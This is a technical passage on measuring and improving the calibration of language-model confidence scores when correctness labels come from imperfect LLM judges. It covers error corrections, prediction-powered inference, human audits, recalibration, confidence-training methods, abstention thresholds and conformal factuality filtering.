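A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 90% of the answers in a group are right, the fraction it accepts is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83. If 50% are right, the fraction is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. A perfectly calibrated model that scores half its answers at 0.9 and half at 0.5 therefore seems seven points overconfident in the first group and five points underconfident in the second. Its measured ECE is 0.06, although its true ECE is zero.

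The errors cancel where the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this point as

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity),

which is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, for this judge. Any group with a higher accuracy looks worse than it is, and any group with a lower accuracy looks better. The reliability diagram of a calibrated model is a straight line with a slope of 0.7 instead of 1. Collecting more answers only makes the wrong line more precise.

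A miscalibrated model can also appear perfectly calibrated. If a model gives a score of 0.83 to answers that are right 90% of the time and 0.55 to answers that are right 50% of the time, its measured ECE with this judge is zero, because the judge marks 83% and 55% of those answers correct. Penso's formula for random annotation errors describes the same effect for two categories when sensitivity and specificity are equal.

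### Errors that depend on confidence

The straight line assumes that the judge is equally reliable at every confidence level. But claims that a model makes confidently may also be the ones that a judge finds plausible. Suppose that 70% of the claims scored 0.8 are true, so the model is ten points overconfident. The judge still accepts 90% of true claims, but in this group it rejects only 40% of false ones. It accepts

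0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.81.

The scores now look almost perfectly calibrated. With a specificity of 0.8, the judge would have accepted 69%, and the overconfidence would have been visible. The examiner would not see this problem in the judge's average performance over all claims, because the judge could still have an overall specificity of 0.8 if it rejected more than 80% of the false claims with lower scores.

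Researchers sometimes flip some labels at random to test whether wrong labels could explain a result. For example, *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) flips 10%, 20% and 30% of the reference labels and finds that its main result barely changes. This is good evidence against random errors as the explanation. The test can't rule out errors that become more common as confidence rises, because random flips affect all confidence levels equally.

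Random label errors can have large effects if developers use the labels to set a threshold. *IntroConformal* (2026) chooses a threshold for filtering claims about images so that few false ones remain. When the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, the threshold rose and the abstention rate increased from 25% to 77%. Most of the claims were apparently true, so the flips made the system seem less reliable than it was.

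### Length bias in both the score and the judge

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four datasets and four models, changing only how answers were judged correct. They found that a shared length bias affects many published comparisons. Longer answers tend to get lower confidence when the score is the probability of the whole answer, and their extra words reduce precision, which lowers their ROUGE scores. When both the confidence score and the correctness measure penalise length, the two agree even if length is unrelated to truth.

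Suppose a confidence score depends only on length, with 100 short answers scored 0.70 and 100 long ones scored 0.35. In each group, 70 answers are right, so the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its true AUROC is 0.5. The judge rejects every wrong answer and accepts every right short answer, but only half of the right long ones.

| Answers | Confidence | Truly right | Accepted by the judge |
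|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short | 0.70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 long | 0.35 | 70 | 35 |

With the judge's labels, the AUROC is 0.68 and the score looks perfectly calibrated. Santilli and colleagues found that scores based only on length were competitive with real uncertainty methods under overlap and similarity judges, but came last under language-model judges. They conclude that language models are the safest of the automatic judges they tested, as long as researchers first check them against human labels for the task.

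They also proved that any property that affects both the score and the judge's errors causes the same distortion. Writing style could be such a property when one language model states its confidence and another judges the answer, but they did not test this.

### Likely, agreeable and self-written text

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language-model judges overrate text to which a language model assigns high probability. They subtracted human ratings from the judge's ratings and correlated the difference with the text's log probability. The correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 on descriptions generated from structured data, and 0.43 and 0.21 on corrections of grammatical errors. Both models are old, and the researchers had to use Llama 2's probabilities for GPT-3.5 as well. If newer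 judges have this bias, it would especially affect the measured calibration of confidence scores based on token probabilities, because the judges would be most lenient on the answers with the highest scores.

Some language models accept nearly everything when used as judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by students. Human experts had labelled the feedback that six of the models had written and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

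High agreement with experts can hide this bias. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would agree with the experts on 91% of the feedback, but a program that accepted everything would agree with them on 92.5%. In a reliability diagram, this judge would make a group with no valid feedback appear 75% valid and a group with only valid feedback appear 96% valid. Answers that a calibrated model gave with a confidence of 0.5 would appear to be right 86% of the time.

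Judges may also favour their own text. But a judge may rate its own responses higher because they are better, so Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared the ratings from nine language models with human ratings of the same responses. They estimated how much higher a judge rates its own responses than equally good ones from other models, allowing for differences in strictness between judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses and those of related models. Older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own responses too low.

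The most extreme case is when the same model supplies both the confidence score and the correctness label. If the model has learned a false claim, it is likely to assign the claim a high P(True) and then label it correct. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate a method's results. Using a judge from another company reduces the risk, but two models trained on similar text may still have learned the same false claims.

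### AUROC under random errors

Random label errors also lower the AUROC. If a judge flips each label with probability p, Ielanskyi and colleagues give the measured value as

AUROC_noisy = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

A true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 when 10% of the labels are wrong. A score that orders answers at random stays at 0.50, because wrong labels can't make random order worse.

In their proof, Ielanskyi and colleagues assume that right and wrong answers are equally common. We can remove this assumption. Let u be the share of truly right answers among those the judge labels right, and v the share of truly wrong answers among those it labels wrong. If errors don't depend on the confidence score, then

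AUROC_noisy = 0.5 + (u + v − 1) × (AUROC − 0.5).

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, u and v are both 1 − p, which gives the original formula. Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 answers are right and the judge flips 10% of the labels. It labels 180 answers as wrong, but only 90 of them are wrong, so v, the fraction of "wrong" labels that are correct, is 0.5. It labels 820 answers as right, and 810 of them are right, so u, the same fraction for "right" labels, is 0.988. A true AUROC of 0.80 is then measured as 0.65, whereas the original formula predicts 0.74.

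| Share of answers that are right | Measured AUROC (true value 0.80, 10% of labels flipped) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.65 |
| 95% | 0.59 |

On a single set of answers, random labelling errors shrink every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough data they leave the ranking of methods unchanged. Santilli and colleagues make the same point about rankings. But these errors can distort comparisons between models. If two models' scores discriminate equally well, the more accurate model will appear to have the worse scores because it gives fewer wrong answers.

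### Inverting the error rates

If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the earlier formula for the true share of right answers:

A = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, correcting a measured share of 0.83 gives (0.83 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.9, and correcting 0.55 gives 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. They use it for overall accuracy, but an examiner can also apply it to each score group before drawing a reliability diagram.

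An examiner has to estimate the judge's error rates on cases that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues show that these cases can have a different proportion of wrong answers from the test set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. The examiner could therefore measure the judge on a set with many wrong answers and use those error rates for a model that makes few mistakes.

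Correcting a calibration measurement also requires the rates to be the same at every confidence level; otherwise, the examiner must measure them at each level. Among the claims scored 0.8 in the earlier example, 70% were true and the judge accepted 81%. If the examiner uses the overall specificity of 0.8 instead of the group's 0.4, the corrected share is (0.81 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.87. The model is overconfident on these claims, but it appears well calibrated without a correction and seven points underconfident with this one.

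The correction also magnifies sampling error. Dividing by 0.7 makes the sampling error of the accepted share 1.4 times as large, before adding the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With the agreeable judge, the divisor is only 0.21, which makes the sampling error almost five times as large. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 gives no information, because it accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

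### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the error rates. The judge labels all the claims, people label a random sample of them, and the examiner uses the sample to measure how far the judge's verdicts are off on average:

estimate = judge's share on all claims − (judge's share − people's share on the sample).

Suppose the judge accepts 81% of 10,000 claims scored 0.8. In a random sample of 200 of these claims, the judge accepts 164 and people accept 142. The difference is 22/200, or 0.11, so the estimated accuracy is 0.81 − 0.11 = 0.70. This is below the score of 0.8, which shows overconfidence that the judge's labels alone had hidden, and the calculation doesn't require knowing the judge's specificity in this group.

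The main requirement is that the human-labelled claims are a random sample of the group being assessed. The estimate can be wrong if annotators skip difficult claims or if the examiner uses one correction for all confidence levels.

The judge is also not always worth using. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the precision of each method. The table applies them to a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, when people label 200 claims in a score group and the judge labels a very large number. In the last row, the judge's error rates are estimated from 1,000 human labels pooled from five such groups, 700 of them "right" and 300 "wrong". The figures are the margins of a 95% interval in percentage points.

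| Method | 90% of claims right | 50% of claims right |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 | ±6.9 |
| Inverted error rates from the group's own labels | ±6.2 | ±7.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 | ±5.3 |
| PPI++ | ±3.4 | ±4.9 |
| Inverted error rates from all 1,000 labels | ±2.9 | ±3.6 |

In the group with 90% right, ordinary prediction-powered inference is less precise than human labels alone. The judge is wrong on 11% of these claims, so its errors add more noise than its extra verdicts remove. PPI++ solves this by giving the judge a weight λ:

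estimate = people's share on the sample + λ × (judge's share on all claims − judge's share on the sample).

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary method, and with λ = 0 the judge's labels are not used. The best value of λ in the group with 90% right is 0.45. Chen and colleagues show that for right-or-wrong labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise in large samples as any method can be without further assumptions.

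Inverting pooled error rates gives the narrowest intervals because it also assumes that the judge is equally reliable in every group. If that assumption is false, the intervals are still narrow but centered on the wrong values. Applying PPI++ within each group is safer for measuring calibration.

### Several judges

Using more judges reduces random variation in the measured AUROC. Ielanskyi and colleagues calculate the AUROC separately for each judge, using different models and prompts as judges, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation could reach 0.04, which is as large as many differences between methods. Four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judge calls for their experiments cost about $40.

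Averaging can't remove errors that the judges share. If three judges with a specificity of 0.8 make independent errors, a majority vote has a specificity of about 0.90. If they all accept the same false claims, the vote's specificity stays at 0.80. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

They got better results by rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges rejected it. This rule rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its estimate of each model's share of valid feedback was off by at most 2.8 percentage points. But the rule would still be a poor way to measure calibration. If only half the feedback in some score group were valid, the rule would accept about 82% of it. The errors in the overall estimates could be small because over 86% of every model's feedback was valid.

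Jain and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each judge's error rates together with the quality of the feedback. With human labels for five of the models that wrote feedback, the largest error fell to 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge's error rates do not depend on which model wrote the feedback, but the findings on self-written text give reason to doubt this.

### The noise-corrected ECE

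In October 2026, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* combined the inversion with the ECE. It replaces each label, coded 1 or 0, with

(label − false-acceptance rate) / (sensitivity − false-acceptance rate),

where the false-acceptance rate is 1 − specificity. For the familiar judge, "right" becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14 and "wrong" becomes (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −0.29. These numbers are not probabilities, but their average is correct. In the group where the judge accepts 83%, it is 0.83 × 1.14 − 0.17 × 0.29 = 0.90. The examiner then uses the corrected labels to calculate the ECE as usual. If several judges label the same claims, their corrected labels can be averaged, with more weight for the reliable ones.

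The method can estimate the judges' error rates without any true labels if at least three judges label each case. If the judges make independent errors, their verdicts are correlated only because each is related to the truth, so each judge's error rates can be estimated from the pattern of agreement. Two judges are enough if the cases also fall into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group with different shares of right answers.

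Independence is a strong assumption for language models. Three copies of the same judge that always give the same verdict would appear to make no errors. The method also assumes that error rates do not vary with the confidence score, so it would miss the overconfidence in the example with a specificity of 0.4.

The experiments cover classifiers, not generated text. Even on simulated data that met the assumptions, with 8,000 cases and three annotators, the estimated ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier was off by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points on average. Another test used photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by three people. When the researchers adjusted a classifier's scores to match the average of these labels, the ECE against the same labels fell from 2.8% to 0.45%, but the ECE against the original reference labels rose. The noise-corrected ECE also rose, correctly indicating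 that calibration had become worse. This is encouraging because nobody knew whether the assumptions held for these photographs, but it is a single comparison.

### A human audit

The safest way to measure calibration with an automatic judge is to have people check a random sample from each score group. The examiner should set the groups, the labelling instructions and the judge's prompt before seeing any results. A pilot of about 50 claims will usually reveal unclear instructions. If the instructions then change, the examiner should leave the pilot's labels out of the final audit.

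Annotators should not see the confidence score, the judge's verdict or the name of the model, since any of these could influence them. Two people should label each claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Ideally, each response should supply only one claim, because related claims add less information.

The table gives the number of claims that people have to label in each score group to get a 95% interval of a given width. The last column assumes that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and that many more claims have only the judge's label.

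| Share of claims right | Human labels alone, ±10 points | Human labels alone, ±5 points | PPI++, ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 96 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 168 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 195 |

Five groups of 200 claims are a reasonable default. For the claims scored 0.8, of which 70% are true, PPI++ with 200 human labels gives an interval from about 64% to 76%, which is enough to establish that the model is overconfident. The judge, which has a specificity of only 0.4 in this group, contributes very little, since human labels alone would give the same interval to the nearest point.

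Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. The example is favourable because the judge accepts 30% of the answers and has a specificity of 0.7, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend below it. Their method starts with about ten right and ten wrong answers, uses them to estimate the judge's error rates roughly, and then decides how many more of each to collect. Examiners don't know which answers are right before labelling them, so they may select answers by the judge's verdict instead. This distorts the measured sensitivity and specificity unless they weight each answer to compensate.

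An examiner who wants to pool the judge's error rates across groups should first compare the rates. With about 20 wrong claims in each of two groups, there is an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 0.8 to 0.4, but detecting a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 with the same probability takes about 290 per group. In a high-confidence group where 90% of claims are right, 200 labels include only about 20 wrong claims. If the judge rejects 16 of them, the 95% interval for its specificity is 58% to 92%. Finding no significant difference in such a small sample doesn't justify pooling.

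Jain and colleagues needed an estimated 200 person-hours to label about 5,000 pieces of feedback, about two and a half minutes each. At that speed, labeling 1,000 claims with two annotators each would take about 80 person-hours, which is considerable but manageable. Claims that require a search for evidence will probably take longer.

An audit corrects the judge towards the human verdicts, so any errors in those verdicts remain. If annotators mislabel 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a group in which 90% of claims are true will appear to have 86% true, however large the sample. The examiner should report how often the annotators disagreed and have experts recheck some of the claims on which the annotators agreed. The examiner should also repeat the audit whenever the judge, its prompt or the model under test changes, because each can change the error rates.

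## Adjusting confidence scores and withholding doubtful claims

Suppose an audit finds that the claims a model scores at 0.95 are right 80% of the time, and those it scores at 0.7 are right 60%. The developer can correct the scores without changing the model, as with a classifier. Platt scaling here multiplies the logit of each score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.47 and adds 0.01. When the results are converted back to probabilities, 0.95 becomes 0.80 and 0.7 becomes 0.60. The same adjustment turns 0.9, which the audit did not cover, into 0.74.

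Language models often state 100% confidence, but a score of 1 has an infinite logit. The developer can cap the scores at 0.99, or use histogram binning with one bin for each stated percentage. Binning suits models that use only a few round numbers, if the audit includes enough claims at each number.

The labels should come from people, or from a judge whose errors the developer has corrected for. Otherwise the rule copies the judge's errors.

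### Splitting by response

The developer fits the rule on some labelled claims and tests it on others. All claims from one response must go on the same side of this split, because they tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose the audit's 60 claims with a score of 0.95 come from two biographies, 30 from each. In one biography, all 30 are right. In the other, the model confused two people with the same name, and only 10 are right. If the developer splits the claims at random, each half has about 20 right out of 30. The fitted rule changes 0.95 to about 0.67 and appears accurate on the test half. If the developer instead fits the rule on one biography and tests it on the other, the rule changes 0.95 to either 1.0 or 0.33, and the test shows a gap of 67 percentage points. The second result better reflects the uncertainty, since two biographies provide very little evidence about the next one.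 Several responses to the same question should also stay in the same half, because they may repeat the same mistake.

### New topics, lengths and models

A recalibration rule depends on the mix of claims in the audit used to fit it. Suppose half the claims scored 0.9 are about geography, where 85% are right, and half are about minor politicians, where 55% are right. The rule changes 0.9 to 0.70. If claims about minor politicians later make up 90% of those originally scored 0.9, only 58% of the claims with that score will be right, and the corrected score will be 12 percentage points too high.

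Longer responses can cause the same problem. A model asked for a longer biography has to add more obscure details, and if it still assigns them 90% confidence, the old correction will be too small. The same percentages may also correspond to different accuracy in a new version of the model, so the developer has to refit the correction.

Liu and Wang tested LitCab, an existing method that adjusts a model's token probabilities with a small trained layer. On FactBench, it raised the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.162 to 0.212. On LongFact and biographies, the ECE changed by no more than 0.002. A fitted correction can therefore make calibration worse, though this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

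### Why recalibration cannot create discrimination

If a rule calculates new confidence scores from the old scores alone, claims with the same old score get the same new score. If higher old scores always lead to higher new ones, the claims stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change.

On LongFact, 74.5% of the Llama model's claims were right, and the AUROC of its scores was 0.591. If the scores formed two equally large groups, this AUROC would mean that about 81% of the claims in one group were right and 68% in the other. Perfect recalibration could only assign scores of 0.81 and 0.68 to the two groups. Separating right claims from wrong ones any better would require either giving the rule more information, such as the topic or the agreement between sampled responses, or training the model itself.

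### LoVeC: rewards for accurate confidence

To train a model to score its own sentences with LoVeC, Zhang and colleagues have a judge rate the factuality of each sentence from 0 to 10, the same scale as the confidence scores. The judge uses Wikipedia pages or search results. One version of LoVeC uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's responses and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. With confidence c and factuality f both divided by 10, the reward increases with

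f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c).

This is the log loss with its sign reversed, so the expected reward is highest when the confidence equals the expected factuality. A reward based on the absolute difference between c and f would encourage exaggeration. If a sentence had a 70% chance of being entirely right and was otherwise entirely wrong, a confidence of 1.0 would maximize the expected reward. In experiments, the logarithmic reward worked better than rewards based on absolute or squared differences.

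The other version learns from pairs of responses with identical sentences. The preferred response has the judge's ratings as its confidence scores, and the rejected one has random scores that differ from those ratings.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on questions from WildHallu and tested them on other WildHallu questions, 183 biographies and PopQA, a set of questions on varied topics. GPT-4o judged the test responses. The table shows Llama's calibration error first, then the rank correlation between confidence and factuality, both in percent. LUQ is an earlier method that compares several sampled responses.

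| Method | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.0 / 9.1 | 24.1 / 1.2 | 23.7 / 4.9 |
| LUQ | 21.5 / 56.8 | 29.5 / 63.8 | 23.2 / 62.5 |
| LoVeC with rewards | 8.2 / 63.1 | 11.1 / 68.7 | 5.1 / 63.0 |
| LoVeC with pairs | 5.4 / 62.1 | 6.1 / 67.4 | 4.0 / 62.6 |

On WildHallu, the untrained model already had a low calibration error, but its scores were almost unrelated to factuality. Training mainly improved discrimination on this set, and improved both calibration and discrimination on the other two. LoVeC was about 20 times faster than LUQ because it needs only one response.

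The calibration error has an unusual meaning here because the labels are ratings. A confidence of 0.8 is well calibrated if the sentences given that score have an average rating of 0.8, even if few of them are entirely right. GPT-4o also labelled the training pairs, so the version trained on them may have learned some of GPT-4o's errors. This is less of a concern for the version trained with rewards, because a copy of the trained model supplied its labels.

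### CURE: confidence first, accuracy second

Liu and Wang's results on claim-level calibration come from CURE, a method in which the model lists atomic claims with a confidence score for each and then writes its answer from them. VeriScore labels the claims, and a larger Llama model revises the scores that do not match the labels. The target score is above 0.8 if the evidence supports the claim, about 0.5 if the evidence is inconclusive and near 0 if the claim is unsupported. Training then favours the revised list over the original, which contains the same claims. These targets depend on each claim's label rather than its probability of being correct, so if claims of some kind are right 70% of the time, training pushes their scores up in 70% of cases and down in the rest.

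CURE rewards the model for correct claims only after this stage, and this reward does not apply to the confidence scores. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after each stage. Liu and Wang calculated the untrained model's confidence from token probabilities.

| After this stage | FactBench: ECE | AUROC | Biographies: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.162 | 0.541 | 0.124 | 0.691 |
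| Training on corrected examples | 0.137 | 0.563 | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Rewards for relevant, checkable claims | 0.157 | 0.605 | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Confidence training | 0.159 | 0.648 | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Rewards for right claims | 0.136 | 0.667 | 0.189 | 0.676 |

Confidence training more than halved the ECE on biographies. On FactBench, it left the ECE almost unchanged but improved discrimination. CURE also improved a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on FactBench, raising the share of correct claims from 53% to 80% and the AUROC from 0.512 to 0.661.

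Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together. As more claims became right, high confidence was rewarded in almost all cases, and about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. A version of this joint reward that gave wrong claims more weight reached an ECE of 0.143, a Brier score of 0.188 and an AUROC of 0.621 on FactBench. Full CURE reached 0.136, 0.195 and 0.667, so the case for separate stages depends mainly on AUROC.

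### AUROC or ECE?

Liu and Wang give AUROC more weight because a model can get a good ECE or Brier score by stating its average accuracy for every claim. This objection is fair for ECE but weaker for the Brier score, which also rewards discrimination. CURE's scores are too poorly calibrated to benefit from this weakness in the metrics. On FactBench, 84.4% of CURE's claims were correct, so assigning each claim a confidence of 0.844 would give a Brier score of about 0.13, better than CURE's 0.195.

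A user who acts on the scores themselves needs calibration as well as a high AUROC. For example, an editor might print claims with a stated confidence of at least 80% and check the rest. She needs discrimination so that the errors are concentrated among the claims she checks, and calibration so that she knows how many errors to expect in print. A developer could reasonably choose the method with the best AUROC and then recalibrate its scores on labelled claims, because recalibration can't repair poor discrimination.

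### CASS: tags instead of numbers

Luo and colleagues designed CASS for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and CASS tags the step "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to use only the reliable steps. CASS trains the model, with the ordinary log loss, to produce both the tagged reasoning and the rewritten answers.

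Luo and colleagues tested five models on five sets of questions, using the VeriScore F1. CASS raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5 to 71.8, and that of Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 73.1. A Llama model trained to decline whole questions scored only 24.2, because refusing a question also discards the correct claims the model could have made. Both parts of CASS contributed. Llama averaged 67.8 when trained on the rewritten answers without tags, and 65.0 when trained on the tags with the original answers.

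The Qwen models' F1 was higher, but their answers were 56% to 63% shorter. The training labels and the evaluation scores both came from VeriScore, so some of the gain may come from adapting to its errors.

Luo and colleagues also left the calibration of CASS largely untested. They measured how well its tags discriminate and reported an improvement, but the tags are not probabilities. To obtain a confidence score, a developer would have to measure how often claims from steps tagged "reliable" are right.

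### When an answer is worth giving

Withholding doubtful claims requires a threshold, which should depend on the cost of an error. Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the instructions of a test. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

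p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the model should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but this doesn't match its formula. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

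The rule also works for single claims. In CURE's last stage, a right claim adds 0.4 points and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be right. But the rule needs calibrated scores. With t = 0.75, the rule favors including a claim with a stated confidence of 0.9, but if such claims are right only 70% of the time, each one lowers the score by 0.2 points on average.

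Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its probability of being right is above a stated threshold t. The model doesn't have to state a percentage. An examiner can test this by asking the same questions with t = 0.7 and t = 0.8. The answers the model gives at 0.7 but withholds at 0.8 should be right between 70% and 80% of the time. The accuracy of all answers at t = 0.7 is a weaker check, since it should be well above 70% if the model is nearly certain of many of them.

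### A test of stated incentives

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to such incentives when the prompt merely describes them. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining if p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. When a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

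The table shows results on short PopQA questions. The last column is for a simpler method that gives only the answers with the highest stated confidence and answers the same number of questions as I-CALM.

| Model | Asked directly: answered / wrong | I-CALM: answered / wrong | Confidence cut-off: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% / 53.3% | 56.4% / 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% / 44.4% | 70.6% / 32.2% | 33.0% |
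| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% / 68.3% | 44.7% / 51.5% | 57.1% |

The "wrong" figures are shares of the answers given. I-CALM lowered them for every model, but the simple cut-off did slightly better for GPT-5 mini. If the models had answered only when their true probability of being correct was above 0.7, no more than 30% of their answers should have been wrong on average, but all three models exceeded 30%.

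Models did not follow the payoffs closely either. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which raises the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to 99.4%. The share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they raised the payoff for abstaining to 40, the best policy was never to answer, but the model still gave about two-thirds of the answers it had right. Stated payoffs can make a model more cautious, but a developer can't rely on them to set an exact threshold. The experiments also cover only questions with one short answer.

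### Conformal factuality

A developer can also use labelled responses to set the threshold so that a chosen share of responses contains no errors after filtering. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) do this in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets limits from ranked past cases.

Suppose the developer has nine labelled responses and wants at least 80% of filtered responses to be fully right. For each response, she finds the highest score of any wrong claim. Removing every claim up to that score would leave only right ones. In order, the nine values are

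0 (no wrong claims), 0.30, 0.42, 0.50, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.93.

With n responses and an accepted failure rate α, the threshold is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the ranking, with the position rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.78, and the developer deletes every claim that scores 0.78 or less. If the next response comes from the same population, the highest score among its wrong claims is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of these places, that score is no higher than 0.78, so every claim left after filtering is correct.

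The guarantee holds for any scores, even random ones. Dividing all scores by ten would divide the threshold by ten and leave the same text. The method therefore doesn't show that claims scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, as calibration requires. The 80% in the guarantee is the chance that an entire filtered response is right. If a response has five independent claims left, each must be about 96% likely to be right for the whole response to have an 80% chance.

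The guarantee also holds only on average across responses. If 98% of filtered biographies of famous people are fully correct but only 62% of those of obscure people are, an equal mix meets the 80% target even though 38% of the biographies of obscure people contain an error. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) extends the guarantee to each of several groups, but notes that a filter that meets it may still keep very few claims.

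### What the guarantee costs

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They split the data by question, so that claims from the same response were never in both parts. For biographies, the share of fully correct responses rose from about 25% to 80%, but the filter removed about half the claims. On questions from Google users, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, removing a tenth had a similar effect.

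In one example, GPT-4 described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a historian, named his party and summarised his campaigns. The filtered text kept only the claims that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia, born in 1848, who died in 1933. Deleting claims can also break an argument by removing a step that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

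A filter can delete everything, and an empty response counts as fully correct. Suppose 40 of 100 filtered responses are empty, and 40 of the other 60 are fully correct. The filter meets the 80% target, but only 67% of the non-empty responses are fully correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting both the share of responses that are non-empty and the share of those that are fully correct. They tested models that answer from a supplied reference text and found that strict targets often left little useful content. The guarantee also failed when the new questions differed from the labelled ones or when the researchers added distracting material, so developers need labelled responses that closely match actual use.

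Under the guarantee, a claim is "right" if the judge accepts it. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. They counted subjective claims as right and unverifiable ones as wrong, and other choices would have led to other thresholds. If the judge is unreliable, the true share of fully right responses can be far from the guaranteed share. Suppose each filtered response has ten claims and the judge finds no errors in 80% of the responses, but 5% of the claims it accepts are false. If these errors are independent, only about 60% of the approved responses, or 48% of all responses, are fully right.
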